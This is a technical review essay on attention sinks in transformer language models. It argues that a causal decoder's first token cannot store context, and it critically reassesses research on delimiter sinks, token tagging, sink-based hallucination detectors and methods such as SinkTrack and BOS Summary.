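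A shared bias can matter a lot without describing the input, like the intercept of a regression line. Qwen's chat format always starts with the same control token, so a sink at position 0 has the same value vector whether the video shows a helicopter or a dog. Even when Yoo and colleagues lifted the causal mask so that the sinks could attend to later tokens, the head outputs at the sinks stayed nearly identical. Calling this signal "global" means that it reaches every token, not that it summarises the video.

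### Does the model park information there?

A stronger claim about sinks is that the model uses them for storage. In their review of earlier work, Rizwan and colleagues contrast the view that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to with the view that it is a "staging area" where the model stores information to retrieve later. They cite one paper for each view, but neither paper quite makes the claim.

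They cite Khalil's *The Singular Anchor* in support of the null position. According to its abstract, the paper surveys how strongly the first token dominates attention in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models across five kinds of text. The dominance was greatest for short texts and smallest for code. These results measure where attention goes, and the abstract gives no argument that the first token serves as a null position or has any other purpose.

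*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that sinks help to organise information through a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, and release". When later tokens attend to a sink, the attention head adds the sink's value vector to their states as a shared tag, which deeper layers use to recognise the group. The mechanism therefore tags the tokens that attended and adds nothing to the sink.

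Zhang and colleagues also limit the parking proposal to sinks that appear at later tokens and vary with the text. They expect that the sink at the first token acts as a bias or switches heads off, as older explanations propose.

Later tokens cannot park information at position 0 for other tokens to read, because the causal mask lets them read that position but not write to it. Rizwan and colleagues note that parking and the alternative explanation predict the same attention pattern, and conclude that only a measurement can decide between them. At the first position of a causal decoder, no measurement is needed because the mask rules out parking.

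The first token could still tag later tokens. In the example, a token that attends to position 0 with a weight of 0.9 receives 0.09 along the direction of v₀, and a token that attends to it with a weight of 0.2 receives 0.02. A deeper layer could use this difference to separate the two tokens. The difference would be context, but it would be in the later tokens' states, so finding it would require probing those states. Zhang and colleagues don't report this use of the first token.

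### What detectors built on sink scores measure

The first token cannot carry information about a model's answer, but some researchers use the attention that it and other sinks receive to predict whether the answer is false. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) built a detector for hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or have no support in the input. For each head, they compute a sink score for every token, which is the average attention it receives from its own position and all later ones. They then train a logistic regression on the k highest scores from each head, in sorted order. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so each answer becomes a list of 1,024 × k numbers.

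Sink scores depend on the attending tokens as much as on the sinks. Suppose a head's weights on position 0 are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in one four-token text and 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in another. The sink scores are 0.9 and 0.5, although the hidden state at position 0 is the same in both. A probe on that state would have an AUC of 0.5, while a classifier using the sink scores could do much better, because each score is an average that includes every later token's attention to position 0.

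The first token doesn't seem to carry most of the useful signal. Binkowski and colleagues found that the highest-scoring sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically BOS, while lower-ranked sinks increasingly come from the generated answer. They describe these lower-ranked sinks as crucial for detection. They also found that the classifier relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors, and BOS usually has a small one.

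The detector outperformed other attention-based methods in most combinations of four models and seven datasets. Several of those methods use closely related measures. One averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, and another subtracts that self-attention from the sink score. Position 0's attention weight on itself is always 1, so it adds zero to the first measure, and its value in the second is its sink score minus one.

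If false answers tend to be longer or shorter than correct ones, the classifier could partly be measuring length. Binkowski and colleagues describe their features as independent of sequence length, but the values of those features vary with length even though their number doesn't. In Rizwan and colleagues' softmax model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, with no change to the weights. Training the same classifier on only the prompt and answer token counts would show how much of its accuracy length can explain.

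## Can attention sinks at later positions store context?

The proof covers only position 0. In "The cat sat." the full stop can attend to the BOS token and all three words, so its hidden state can contain information about the sentence. Attention sinks also form at positions like this one, and the causal mask alone doesn't determine whether they store context. It does prevent the full stop from storing information from the next sentence.

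*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports an average of about 6.7 sinks besides position 0 in two small models, with 43–45% of them at delimiters such as full stops, commas and line breaks. The criterion was generous, so some of these sinks are probably weak. Later sinks may matter more in long texts. When the input to a Pythia model grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the average attention on position 0 fell from 0.015 to 0.008, while the average for the strongest sinks stayed at 0.058.

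### Three tests for a storage claim

A claim that some position stores context should pass three tests:

1. The mask permits it. There must be a path from the stored text to the position, so the text has to come first. (Some vision-language models inherit sinks from an image encoder, where the decoder's mask doesn't apply.)

2. The state varies with the earlier text, and a probe can decode the variation. The probe should compare states at the same token, for example only at full stops, because otherwise it could succeed by recognising the token.

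3. Later tokens use that variation. Activation patching can show this.

Position 0 fails the first test, which makes the other two unnecessary there. Most later positions easily pass the second, since even a single weighted average of value vectors depends on the text, but the third is harder.

To test whether a full stop stores context, a researcher can run the prompts "The review was kind. The author felt" and "The review was cruel. The author felt", then copy the full stop's states at every layer from the second run into the first. If the prediction after "felt" moves from "happy" towards "hurt", later tokens use information about the review from the full stop. Copying the states from "The review was warm." should change the prediction much less. Overwriting the states with zeros or noise isn't a valid test because, as with the BOS state, this could damage the prediction even if the states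 stored no context.

A patch with no effect is weaker evidence. Later tokens can still attend to "kind" directly, so the full stop might contain a copy that they don't need in this prompt. To check, the researcher can also block attention from the second sentence to the words of the first and see whether the prediction stays the same.

### Delimiters that behave like a first token

Sun and colleagues found that delimiter sinks are isolated from context much like the first token. A full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it, but one that becomes a sink attends mostly to itself in the early layers. Its attention output is then close to a single value vector, which the feed-forward block amplifies as it does at position 0. This is consistent with the experiment by Li and colleagues in which a token at position 10 became a sink after they cut it off from its context.

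This is evidence against storage, because such a token takes in little of the text before the amplification starts. Its state can hold little context afterwards either. Sun and colleagues describe the normalised states of tokens with massive activations as sparse and nearly constant, and say that they work like parameters of the model.

By a rough estimate, an attention sink in LLaMA2-7B has little room to store context. Its largest coordinate is about 2,000, while a typical one is 0.2. If the other 4,095 coordinates were all that size, they would form a vector of length 0.2 × √4,095 ≈ 12.8, which is 0.6% of the largest coordinate. Later tokens receive only keys and values computed from the normalised state, and normalisation preserves this ratio. The value matrix can't simply enlarge the other coordinates to compensate, because the same matrix has to work for ordinary tokens.

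But the small coordinates still vary, and a probe that first rescales every coordinate to the same spread could easily read them. A delimiter sink might therefore pass the second test because of information that is barely available to later tokens.

In the layers before the amplification, a delimiter could also collect context and pass it on like any other token. This window is longest in models like Qwen3 8B, where it lasts six layers.

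In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe sinks that form even later, in the middle layers. By then, these tokens have had many layers to take in the text. However, feed-forward blocks turn their states towards the direction of the primary sink, which is often BOS, so a shared direction again obscures whatever information they had collected. Patching would be needed to measure how much of this information later tokens can still use.

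### Catch, tag and release

In the "catch, tag, and release" account, later sinks can function without storing context, because their value vectors only tag the tokens that attend to them. Zhang and colleagues apply the bias and no-op explanations only to the first token, because a bias shouldn't depend on the text and one sink is enough when a head has nothing to retrieve.

They use a two-layer attention model to show how tagging can work. The input is a sequence of numbers containing a separator token, SEP, and the model has to return the average of the numbers after SEP. Each number x has the embedding (x, −1), and SEP has (0, −s), where s is large. The first coordinate is for the number and the second is for the tag.

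Take the input 3, SEP, 1, 2 with s = 20. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their embeddings. The last token, 2, scores 20 against SEP but only 7, 3 and 5 against the numbers 3, 1 and itself, so SEP gets more than 99.999% of its attention. The value matrix removes the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second. SEP's value vector is therefore (0, 20), and that of every number is (0, 1). To within rounding, the first layer gives:

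| Token | Embedding | Attention output | State after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| SEP | (0, −20) | (0, 20) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 20) | (1, 19) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (0, 20) | (2, 19) |

Both numbers after SEP now have a tag of 19, and everything else has a tag of 0. In the second layer, with the simplest weights the theorem allows, the last token's score against each token is the product of their tags. The score is 361 for the two numbers and 0 for the rest, so the last token gives half its attention to 1 and half to 2. The second value matrix keeps only the first coordinate, so the output is 1.5.

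SEP is a strong sink in this model and stores nothing. If the 3 becomes a 4, SEP's final state is still (0, 0). The model works out which numbers come after SEP and stores this in the states of those numbers. If SEP were at position 0, it couldn't distinguish those numbers from the others, because every other token would come after it and get the same tag.

The theorem shows that, for a given set of weights, the model's output approaches the average as s grows. This makes catch, tag and release sufficient for averaging but doesn't rule out other solutions, so it falls short of the proof claimed in the abstract, that simple tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism.

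### The evidence from Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a real language model by running a prompt through Phi-3 Medium. One head in the third layer had two sinks, each attended to by tokens after it. They reduced the head's outputs to their two or three main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. The tokens fell into groups according to the sink they attended to. The states entering the feed-forward block of layer 17 showed a similar grouping, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the tags.

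The first grouping is almost automatic. If a token puts most of its attention on one sink, its output is mostly that sink's value vector, unless the vector is very short. Tokens that attend to the same sink therefore have similar outputs, so two sinks with any two different value vectors would produce two groups.

A control in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* supports this objection, although it comes from a different model. The paper measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the main pattern of variation across positions follows the attention paid to the sinks. Shuffling the value vectors across positions while keeping the attention weights raised this match from 0.062 to 0.196. The match should have weakened if the sinks' own value vectors were responsible for it, so the weights alone can produce such a pattern, whatever the sinks contain.

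The grouping in layer 17 is more interesting, but the tag may not be its cause. Tokens that attend to the same sink tend to be neighbours, and neighbours share a topic and sentence structure, which could group them without any tag. The clusters alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could, by removing the tag in the third layer and checking whether the later grouping disappears.

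Zhang and colleagues intervened on the model in a different way, by compressing it. Pruning compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Their method, OATS, also keeps a low-rank part, a matrix built from only a few directions. At 50% compression, OATS preserved sinks that two other methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, lost. In one layer, deleting the low-rank part of the query, key and value matrices made the sinks disappear.

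They then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. All three methods performed about equally well without examples. The gap between methods grew with more examples, and the SparseGPT model didn't benefit from examples at all. Tagging would explain this, since a model has to keep the examples apart. But the three methods leave different weights throughout the network, so the models differ in more than their sinks. Deleting the low-rank part in all layers of the OATS model would not show whether tagging is the cause either, because that would damage much more than the tags.

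### What a tag can encode

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) revised *Attention Sinks* in September, seven months after the first version, and made its claim about averaging more modest. *Attention Sinks* presents a minimal problem that the mechanism can solve, and reports that training on this problem produces the mechanism. It also finds that the mechanism appears in more heads of reasoning models and explains more of the variation between their hidden states.

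The revision's most important result for storage is that probes found meaningful information in the tags, such as whether a statement is true. If this result holds, the tags contain more information than they would need just to mark tokens as coming after the separator.

The result doesn't by itself show that the sink stored the truth value. A tag is the product a_it v_t, where v_t is the value vector of the sink at position t and a_it is the weight that token i gives it. Each factor can carry the information:

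- The value vector v_t may depend on the statement. If the sink is the full stop after "Paris is in France", it can attend to the whole sentence, and v_t may contain a verdict on it. This would be storage.

- The weight a_it may depend on the statement even if v_t never changes, as at position 0. A token that already contains the verdict could then get a longer tag after true statements than after false ones, and a probe could detect this.

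Scaling every tag to length 1 before training the probe would distinguish these cases. The weight changes only a tag's length, so a probe that still works must be using v_t. For a BOS token at position 0, the rescaled tags would all be identical.

Even a successful probe on rescaled tags would satisfy only the second test, because the tag direction could be a by-product that no deeper layer uses. The third test would be to swap the tags of a true and a false statement and see whether the model's later answers change.

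### Moving the sink with an inserted token

If later sinks formed to store context, their strength should depend on the text available to store. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports a relevant experiment, though it had a different purpose. In one model with attention gates and one without, the researchers replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and checked which position became the strongest sink.

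To compare early and late positions fairly, they divided the attention each position received by the number of tokens that could attend to it. They also left out the last eighth of the text, where too few tokens follow for a reliable average.

| Position of EOS | EOS is the strongest sink, no gate | EOS is the strongest sink, with gate | Attention on EOS, no gate | Attention on EOS, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
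| Start of the text | 93.0% | 70.6% | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| One quarter in | 87.8% | 75.3% | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| Halfway | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0.199 | 0.055 |
| Three quarters in | 95.3% | 99.0% | 0.237 | 0.086 |

In the model without gates, the strongest sink followed the EOS token in 88–95% of cases. Without any EOS token, position 0 was the strongest sink 58.3% of the time. The gate made the sink much weaker but mostly left it in the same place.

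The first and third rows are the most relevant to storage. EOS has no context to store at the start of the text, but halfway through it can attend to half the text. In the model without gates, it received practically the same attention in both places (0.200 and 0.199), so it evidently became a sink for some reason other than having context to store.

EOS may still have stored something halfway through. The experiment measured attention, and a position can attract attention for one reason and still contain something else that later tokens use. The gated model also gave EOS steadily more attention the later it came. This might reflect a growing store of context, but there are simpler explanations, such as fewer tokens after EOS competing with it for attention.

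Training makes models even less likely to store context at EOS. Developers often use the token to separate unrelated documents in the training data. In that case, the text before EOS is little help in predicting the text after it, so a model gains more from recognising the boundary than from carrying information across it. The same is true of SEP in the averaging task.

### Positions that do store earlier text

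The evidence that models store context is stronger for ordinary punctuation than for attention sinks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) identified a direction in hidden states that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction at all positions eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of that loss.

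A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the information must have come from the words before it, and the loss of accuracy shows that the model used it. The experiment passes all three tests, with ablation along one direction in place of patching. But it included commas whether or not they were attention sinks. A comma without massive activations has far more room for context, so the result may not hold for a full stop with a coordinate of 2,000.

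Developers can also train a model to store text at a chosen position, by changing the mask so that later tokens have no other way to get it. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) put a few extra "gist" tokens after an instruction and blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction itself. The answer could then depend on the instruction only through what the gist tokens stored. The trained models could follow instructions compressed by a factor of up to 26, with little loss of quality.

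*SepLLM* (2024) applies a similar idea to punctuation already in the text. Each token may attend to the first few tokens, to recent tokens and to the separators in between, such as commas and full stops. Once a segment is no longer recent, later tokens can attend only to its separator, so training encourages the model to condense the segment there. With Llama-3-8B, the method more than halved the key-value cache on a set of maths problems, at similar accuracy.

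In *SepLLM*, information can pass through the separators, but it can also pass from one neighbourhood to the next over several layers. Its performance is therefore less direct evidence of storage than that of the gist tokens. *SepLLM* keeps the first tokens because they are attention sinks, and keeps the separators to carry information about the segments before them.

Both methods depend on the storage token's position. If Mu and colleagues had put a single gist token at position 0, before the instruction, training could not have made it a useful summary, because its state would have been the same for every instruction.

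## In which models can the first position depend on later tokens?

Position 0 can depend on later tokens when a model violates one of the proof's three assumptions: a causal mask in every attention layer, no mixing of positions anywhere else, and a token at the true start of the computation. Some architectures violate one of these by design, and others do so only during training or in a particular implementation. In 2026, three research groups gave the first token access to later text to try to make that token useful.

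| Model or setting | Assumption that fails | What the first token's state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder with a classification token | Causal mask | The whole text |
| Vision transformer with register tokens | Causal mask | The whole image |
| Diffusion model | Causal mask | Every position, at each denoising step |
| Prefix language model | Causal mask, within the prefix | The prefix, but not the text after it |
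| Decoder whose first input is an image vector | None | The image, through the input itself |
| Experts or layers that select tokens by rank | No other mixing | The scores of all competing tokens |
| One quantisation scale for a whole sequence | No other mixing | The largest value in the sequence |
| BOS token inside a packed sequence | True start | Earlier documents, but not later text |

### Models without a causal mask

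The idea that a first token summarises its text probably comes from encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT puts a classification token, CLS, in front of every text and has no causal mask. For CLS and the three words of "The cat sat", all 16 entries of its mask would be 0, so CLS can attend to every word from the first layer on. Classifiers built on BERT usually take the final state of CLS as their input. CLS therefore serves the same purpose as the last token in a decoder, and findings about it don't apply to BOS.

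Vision transformers, which split an image into patches, have no causal mask either. Yoo and colleagues review earlier work in which sink tokens with large norms collected global information about the image. Developers have since given some of these models extra tokens, called registers, for the same purpose. A register at the front of the sequence would be a sink at position 0 that stores context about later tokens.

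Many vision-language models pass the output of such an encoder to a decoder. According to the same review, sinks that originate in the encoder bring coarse information about the whole scene into the language model. The decoder's mask can't remove this information because it is already in the input vectors. If no token came before the image, position 0 would hold a vector computed from the entire image. The proof would still apply, as it does for *Causal2Vec*, but the first input would no longer be a plain vocabulary entry. Qwen's chat format prevents this by putting a control token before the image.

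In a prefix language model, the first K tokens can all attend to one another, and later tokens follow the causal rule. With K = 3 in the example, the BOS state can depend on "The" and "cat" but not on "sat". Wu and colleagues extend their convergence theorem to this mask, under which the first token is no longer the only center node. In a deep attention-only network, context converges towards the K prefix tokens together, and each keeps some influence.

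Diffusion models refine all positions together over many steps, with attention in both directions. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) used 553 prompts to search for sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. For each head and step, they identified the position that received the most attention, which was the first position in fewer than 0.2% of cases. The strongest sinks lay in a narrow band, mostly near the start of the text part of the sequence.

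This fits the explanation of the marker at position 0, which relies on the causal mask isolating the first token. When every position can attend to every other, no position gets an unaveraged value vector just because of its position. The sinks also mattered little for image quality. Blocking the strongest one in a middle layer, where it drew 9.5% of the attention, lowered a score for how well the image matches the prompt by only 0.0005, which is within the margin of error.

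### Tokens that compete for computation

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router decides which experts process which tokens. In the usual scheme, token choice, the router scores the experts from each token's own state and picks the few with the highest scores. Token choice preserves causality, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out, so the proof applies unchanged.

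In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens with the highest scores, instead of each token selecting its experts. Suppose an expert processes two of four tokens, and BOS scores 0.6. If the other tokens score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the expert processes BOS. If they score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, it skips BOS. If E is the expert's computation, the state at position 0 becomes h₀ + E(h₀) in the first text and stays h₀ in the second, even if the attention mask blocks all later tokens.

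*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) estimates that more than 50 bits of information per token can leak this way in a model with nine such layers, where each of 16 experts takes an eighth of the tokens. Identifying one entry of Qwen's vocabulary takes at most 17.2 bits, so 50 bits is nearly enough to identify three later tokens.

A trained model can exploit the leak. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters and varied the number of tokens from which each expert chose. The loss dropped abnormally when that number was only 512. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens so that each competed with tokens from unrelated contexts.

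*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) applies the same kind of ranking to whole blocks. Only the k highest-scoring tokens of a sequence pass through a block, and the others skip it. During generation the later tokens don't exist yet, so the model can't compute this ranking. The researchers tested two workarounds:

- An additional training loss pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top k and below 0.5 for the rest. The model can then compare each token with 0.5.
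- A small second network predicts from a token's own state whether it would be in the top k.

With either workaround, the model violates the second assumption during training but satisfies it during generation. Anyone who saves its hidden states needs to check which rule the software applied.

Newer routing schemes avoid the problem in other ways. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) has a version for generation in which each token competes only with the stored scores of earlier tokens and can't change their experts, so BOS has no competitors. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) compares each score with a cutoff from a running average, so each routing decision again depends on only one token.

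The same paper warns about schemes that rank tokens across several texts in a batch. These schemes preserve causality within each text, but they make routing depend on what else the server is processing, which is a privacy concern when customers share a server. The BOS state could then vary with other people's prompts, but it would still contain no information about the text that follows it.

A quantisation scale shared by a whole sequence also makes the first position depend on later tokens, but more weakly. Suppose an 8-bit format has 127 steps on each side of zero and the largest value in the sequence is 12.7. Each step is then 0.1, and a coordinate of 0.5 at position 0 stays at 0.5. If a later token raises the largest value to 38.1, the step grows to 0.3 and the coordinate is rounded to 0.6.

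In many models, however, the largest value is the massive activation at position 0, which sets the scale regardless of later tokens. The effect would therefore appear mainly in layers where this activation is absent or where a later sink has a larger one.

### BOS tokens that don't come first

When developers pack several documents into one training sequence without a mask between them, a probe at a BOS token in the middle of the sequence might well decode the topic of the previous document. But the causal mask still prevents that token from attending to the text after it.

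The state at a BOS token can still help predict the next document if developers pack documents by source. When many code files come in a row, the state at a BOS token between two of them can contain evidence that the next document is code. That evidence comes from the earlier files, not the next one.

In chat formats, the control token that opens the fifth turn of a conversation is the same vocabulary entry as the one at position 0, but it can attend to all four earlier turns. Averaging hidden states over every occurrence of this token would therefore mix one constant state with several that depend on the conversation.

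### Features that keep the first position fixed

Several common design features change how attention works without letting later tokens affect position 0. The proof already covers rotary encodings and sliding windows. Wu and colleagues prove that context still converges towards the first token under a sliding window. If the window covers 4,096 tokens, the first token needs eight layers to influence the 32,000th, and no later token can influence the first.

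Some models give each head a learned sink parameter b, an extra score that belongs to no token. The first token's weight on itself is then

eˢ / (eˢ + eᵇ)

With s = 2 and b = 1, this is 0.73, so the head's output is no longer the full value vector. The score s now matters, but it comes from the first token's own query and key, and b is one of the model's weights, so the output is still the same for every text. An output gate like the one Qiu and colleagues added doesn't change this, because it computes its values from the state at the same position.

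Recurrent models such as Mamba need no attention mask at all. They read a text from left to right and update a memory m at each token:

m_l = A_l m_(l−1) + B_l x_l

y_l = C_l m_l

The model computes A_l, B_l and C_l from the current token x_l. The memory starts at zero, so the first output is C₁B₁x₁, which depends only on the first token. (Tokens count from one here.)

Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* that, in a simplified model with constant weights and the same step size in every channel, the states of later tokens almost always converge exponentially to the first token's direction or its exact opposite. In the real model Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increases with depth.

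Mamba has no softmax, and its coefficients needn't be positive or sum to one. So a fixed attention total can't cause first-token dominance in every architecture, although it seems to be an important cause in transformers.

### Writing the prompt into BOS

In *SINKTRACK*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) tried three ways of putting useful information in BOS, because later tokens attend to it so heavily. They did this in trained models without changing the weights.

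They first overwrote the BOS token's value vector in the key-value cache with an average of the prompt's features, and the model produced meaningless text. The new vector may have outweighed the contributions from all other positions. In the earlier example of a head with a weight of 0.9 on position 0, the other positions contributed a vector of length 0.2, and the short BOS value vector contributed 0.09. A BOS value vector of ordinary length, 2, would contribute 1.8, nine times as much as all other positions together. As with other replacement experiments, the damage isn't evidence that the original vector contained any context.

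A softer method worked. It mixed the BOS state with the average feature vector f:

h₀,new = αh₀ + (1 − α)f

Liu and colleagues tested this on M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 43.83% to 51.02% when they applied it in every layer, and to 60.04% when they applied it in every fifth layer.

The final method, SinkTrack, replaces BOS's attention to itself with attention to the prompt's features, again in every fifth layer. Liu and colleagues describe this as adaptive because BOS can query the prompt for relevant information. Their first version could not be adaptive in this way because it averaged the features into a single vector. One vector supplies one key, so the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query is, as at position 0 under a causal mask. The improved version keeps the features separate, so the attention weights can depend on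 the query.

Even then, the first of these queries is the same for every prompt because it comes from the fixed BOS state, so any difference in what BOS picks up must come from the prompt's keys. A fixed query can still be useful. Yoo and colleagues ranked video and audio tokens by how strongly the sink's query matched them in the fifth layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. Keeping only the top 20% raised accuracy on AVHBench from 70.91% to 71.38%, while removing tokens at random lowered it.

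Liu and colleagues cite a change in the length of BOS's value vector as evidence that BOS had absorbed the prompt. This is weak evidence, because adding the same arbitrary vector for every prompt would also change the length. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave BOS 56% of its attention at the first generated token and 58% at the 1,024th, and took this as a sign of long-term retention. But attention to BOS was almost the same without the injection, so its stability doesn't depend on what BOS contains.

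### Do SinkTrack's gains hold up?

Liu and colleagues highlight SinkTrack's gain on M3CoT, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 44.11% with step-by-step prompting to 66.94%. Zhu and colleagues reran both conditions as baselines for their own method, BOS Summary, and found no gain for this model:

| Model on M3CoT | Step by step, Liu and colleagues | SinkTrack, Liu and colleagues | Step by step, Zhu and colleagues | SinkTrack, Zhu and colleagues |
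|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.11 | 66.94 | 62.99 | 62.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.96 | 51.01 | 49.44 | 50.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.32 | 60.57 | 59.62 | 58.07 |

The groups' scores for the two Gemma models differ by at most 2.5 points, and even the original paper shows almost no gain for these models. The groups disagree mainly on the step-by-step score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is 19 points lower in the original paper.

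The answer format may be one reason. Liu and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which a model forgets the required answer format. If the scoring program couldn't read many of Qwen's answers, SinkTrack may have helped the model follow the format more than it helped it reason about the image. Counting the unreadable answers in both conditions would settle this.

The largest gain on text has a similar weakness. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, rose from 58.19% with step-by-step prompting to 79.83% with SinkTrack. But the model already scored 78.69% when asked to answer directly, so most of the gain came from recovering accuracy lost to the step-by-step prompt.

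### Opening the first row of the mask

Mask relaxation lets a sink attend to later tokens through the model's own attention. Yoo and colleagues relaxed the mask for sink tokens from the layer where the sink first appears to the second-to-last layer. The head outputs at the sink stayed almost identical, and accuracy on AVHBench rose only from 70.91% to 71.08%. Relaxing the mask once, in the fifth layer, gave 71.25%, while starting in the third layer gave 70.67%, slightly below the original 70.91%.

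The outputs probably stayed the same because an open row lets the sink attend to other tokens but doesn't force it to. If the sink scores 12 against itself and 0 against 99 other tokens, it still gives itself more than 99.9% of its attention. The massive activation also makes the sink's state hard to change, since any content it picks up from other tokens is small by comparison.

The experiment may not concern position 0, because the paper lists the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni at index 2, which would be the second or third token of the chat template. The text before that token is also fixed, so the token's normal state would still be the same for every prompt.

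BOS Summary makes a smaller change. While the model processes the prompt, Zhu and colleagues replace the first row of the mask with zeros in one layer. The output of each head at position 0 is then

O₀ = Σ a₀ⱼ vⱼ (sum over the whole prompt)

instead of v₀. All other rows keep the causal mask, and during generation the model works as usual, with the changed BOS entries in its cache.

Changing one row makes the whole model non-causal, because information can then move from "sat" to BOS in the opened layer and from BOS to "The" in the next. In Wu and colleagues' graph, the change adds arrows into the only node that already had arrows to all the others. Two prompts with the same opening therefore no longer share cache entries above the opened layer. The edit itself takes almost no computation, as Zhu and colleagues note, but a service that used it would lose much of the benefit of prefix caching.

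### What the opened BOS state contains

Zhu and colleagues used a retrieval test on 500 image questions to check whether the new BOS state is specific to its prompt. For each question, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens except BOS in the unmodified model. They then subtracted the mean over all 500 inputs from both the BOS states and these averages, and checked whether each BOS state was most similar to the average from its own input. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. In the best layer, the match was correct for 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

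These results show that the BOS state now contains information about its prompt, but a small amount would be enough to produce them. Picking one of 500 equally likely inputs takes about 9 bits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, 97% accuracy requires at least 8.5 bits and 68% at least 5.2. The general look of an image could supply that many. The test also favours the method, because the attention output and the target are both averages over the same prompt.

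The opened state passes the first two of the three tests for a storage claim, because the changed mask permits storage and the state varies with the prompt in a way that can be decoded. The retrieval test can't show whether later tokens use the information.

Letting the first position attend to later tokens also weakened the attention sink. Attention to BOS fell by only 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Qwen3-VL, this attention shifted almost entirely to the question and instruction, while in the Gemma models most of it shifted to the image.

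The timing of the marker may explain the difference. In Llama models, the first position gets its marker within two layers, but the massive activations in Qwen3 8B don't appear until the seventh. If the chosen layer in Qwen3-VL came before that, BOS would average over the prompt like an ordinary token and lose the signal that normally triggers the marker. Measuring the norm of the BOS state after the change would test this guess.

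### How much does BOS Summary help?

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four text benchmarks. The table shows accuracy for each except QuAC, which is scored by word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The added last row shows the best competing score from each column.

| Method | RACE | LogiQA | MathQA | QuAC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.31 | 42.71 | 31.76 | 51.60 | 52.35 |
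| Step by step | 78.62 | 42.24 | 61.24 | 42.69 | 56.20 |
| ZeroTuning | 79.53 | 41.47 | 62.58 | 43.63 | 56.80 |
| SinkTrack | 78.96 | 42.39 | 63.48 | 44.21 | 57.26 |
| BOS Summary | 84.01 | 46.34 | 64.35 | 48.73 | 60.86 |
| Best competitor on each test | 83.31 | 42.71 | 63.48 | 51.60 | 60.28 |

BOS Summary scores 3.60 points higher on average than SinkTrack, the next-best method. Much of this lead comes from RACE and QuAC, where step-by-step prompting hurts the model. All three interventions use step-by-step prompting, and BOS Summary recovers more of the loss than the other two.

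But BOS Summary requires the user to choose a layer for each benchmark, and a user who can do that can also choose a prompt for each benchmark. Against the best competitor on each benchmark, the lead shrinks to 0.58 points. For Gemma-3-12B, the same calculation reduces the lead from 1.44 to 0.41 points.

The remaining differences are hard to separate from noise. The models sampled their answers at random, and each score is an average of three runs. The largest gain over the best competitor was 3.63 points on LogiQA, where the standard deviations were 3.15 for BOS Summary and 5.40 for direct answers. On the image benchmarks, BOS Summary had the highest average accuracy in all four models, by 0.29 to 1.36 points. It also had the best accuracy in all eight comparisons on MMStar and M3CoT, which is harder to attribute to luck.

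BOS Summary also had more ways to fit each benchmark than the other methods. For each model and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues chose its layer using a held-out tenth of the questions, with 32 layers to choose from in Llama-3.1-8B. ZeroTuning had five settings, and SinkTrack had one. Using held-out questions keeps the choice of layer from directly inflating the final scores.

They respond that accuracy is nearly flat over much of the network, so the exact layer hardly matters. A flat curve could mean that the method is robust, or that it has little effect anywhere. No later layer reads the BOS state from the last layer, so opening the row there can't change the answer, and the last layer's score can serve as a control. Only the difference between another layer's score and this one can be due to the method.

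Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest attention shift, 2 points, and improved by 3.60 points over its strongest competitor. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest shift, 52 points, but improved by only 1.36. If the gains came mainly from weakening the sink, larger shifts should bring larger gains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention shifts alone don't explain the gains. This is reasonable, although the two gains aren't directly comparable because one model answered text questions and the other image questions.

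### What these experiments show about unmodified models

The retrieval test supports the proof. The weights are the same with and without the edit, so only the causal mask keeps information about the prompt out of BOS. BOS Summary is therefore not evidence that BOS normally stores context.

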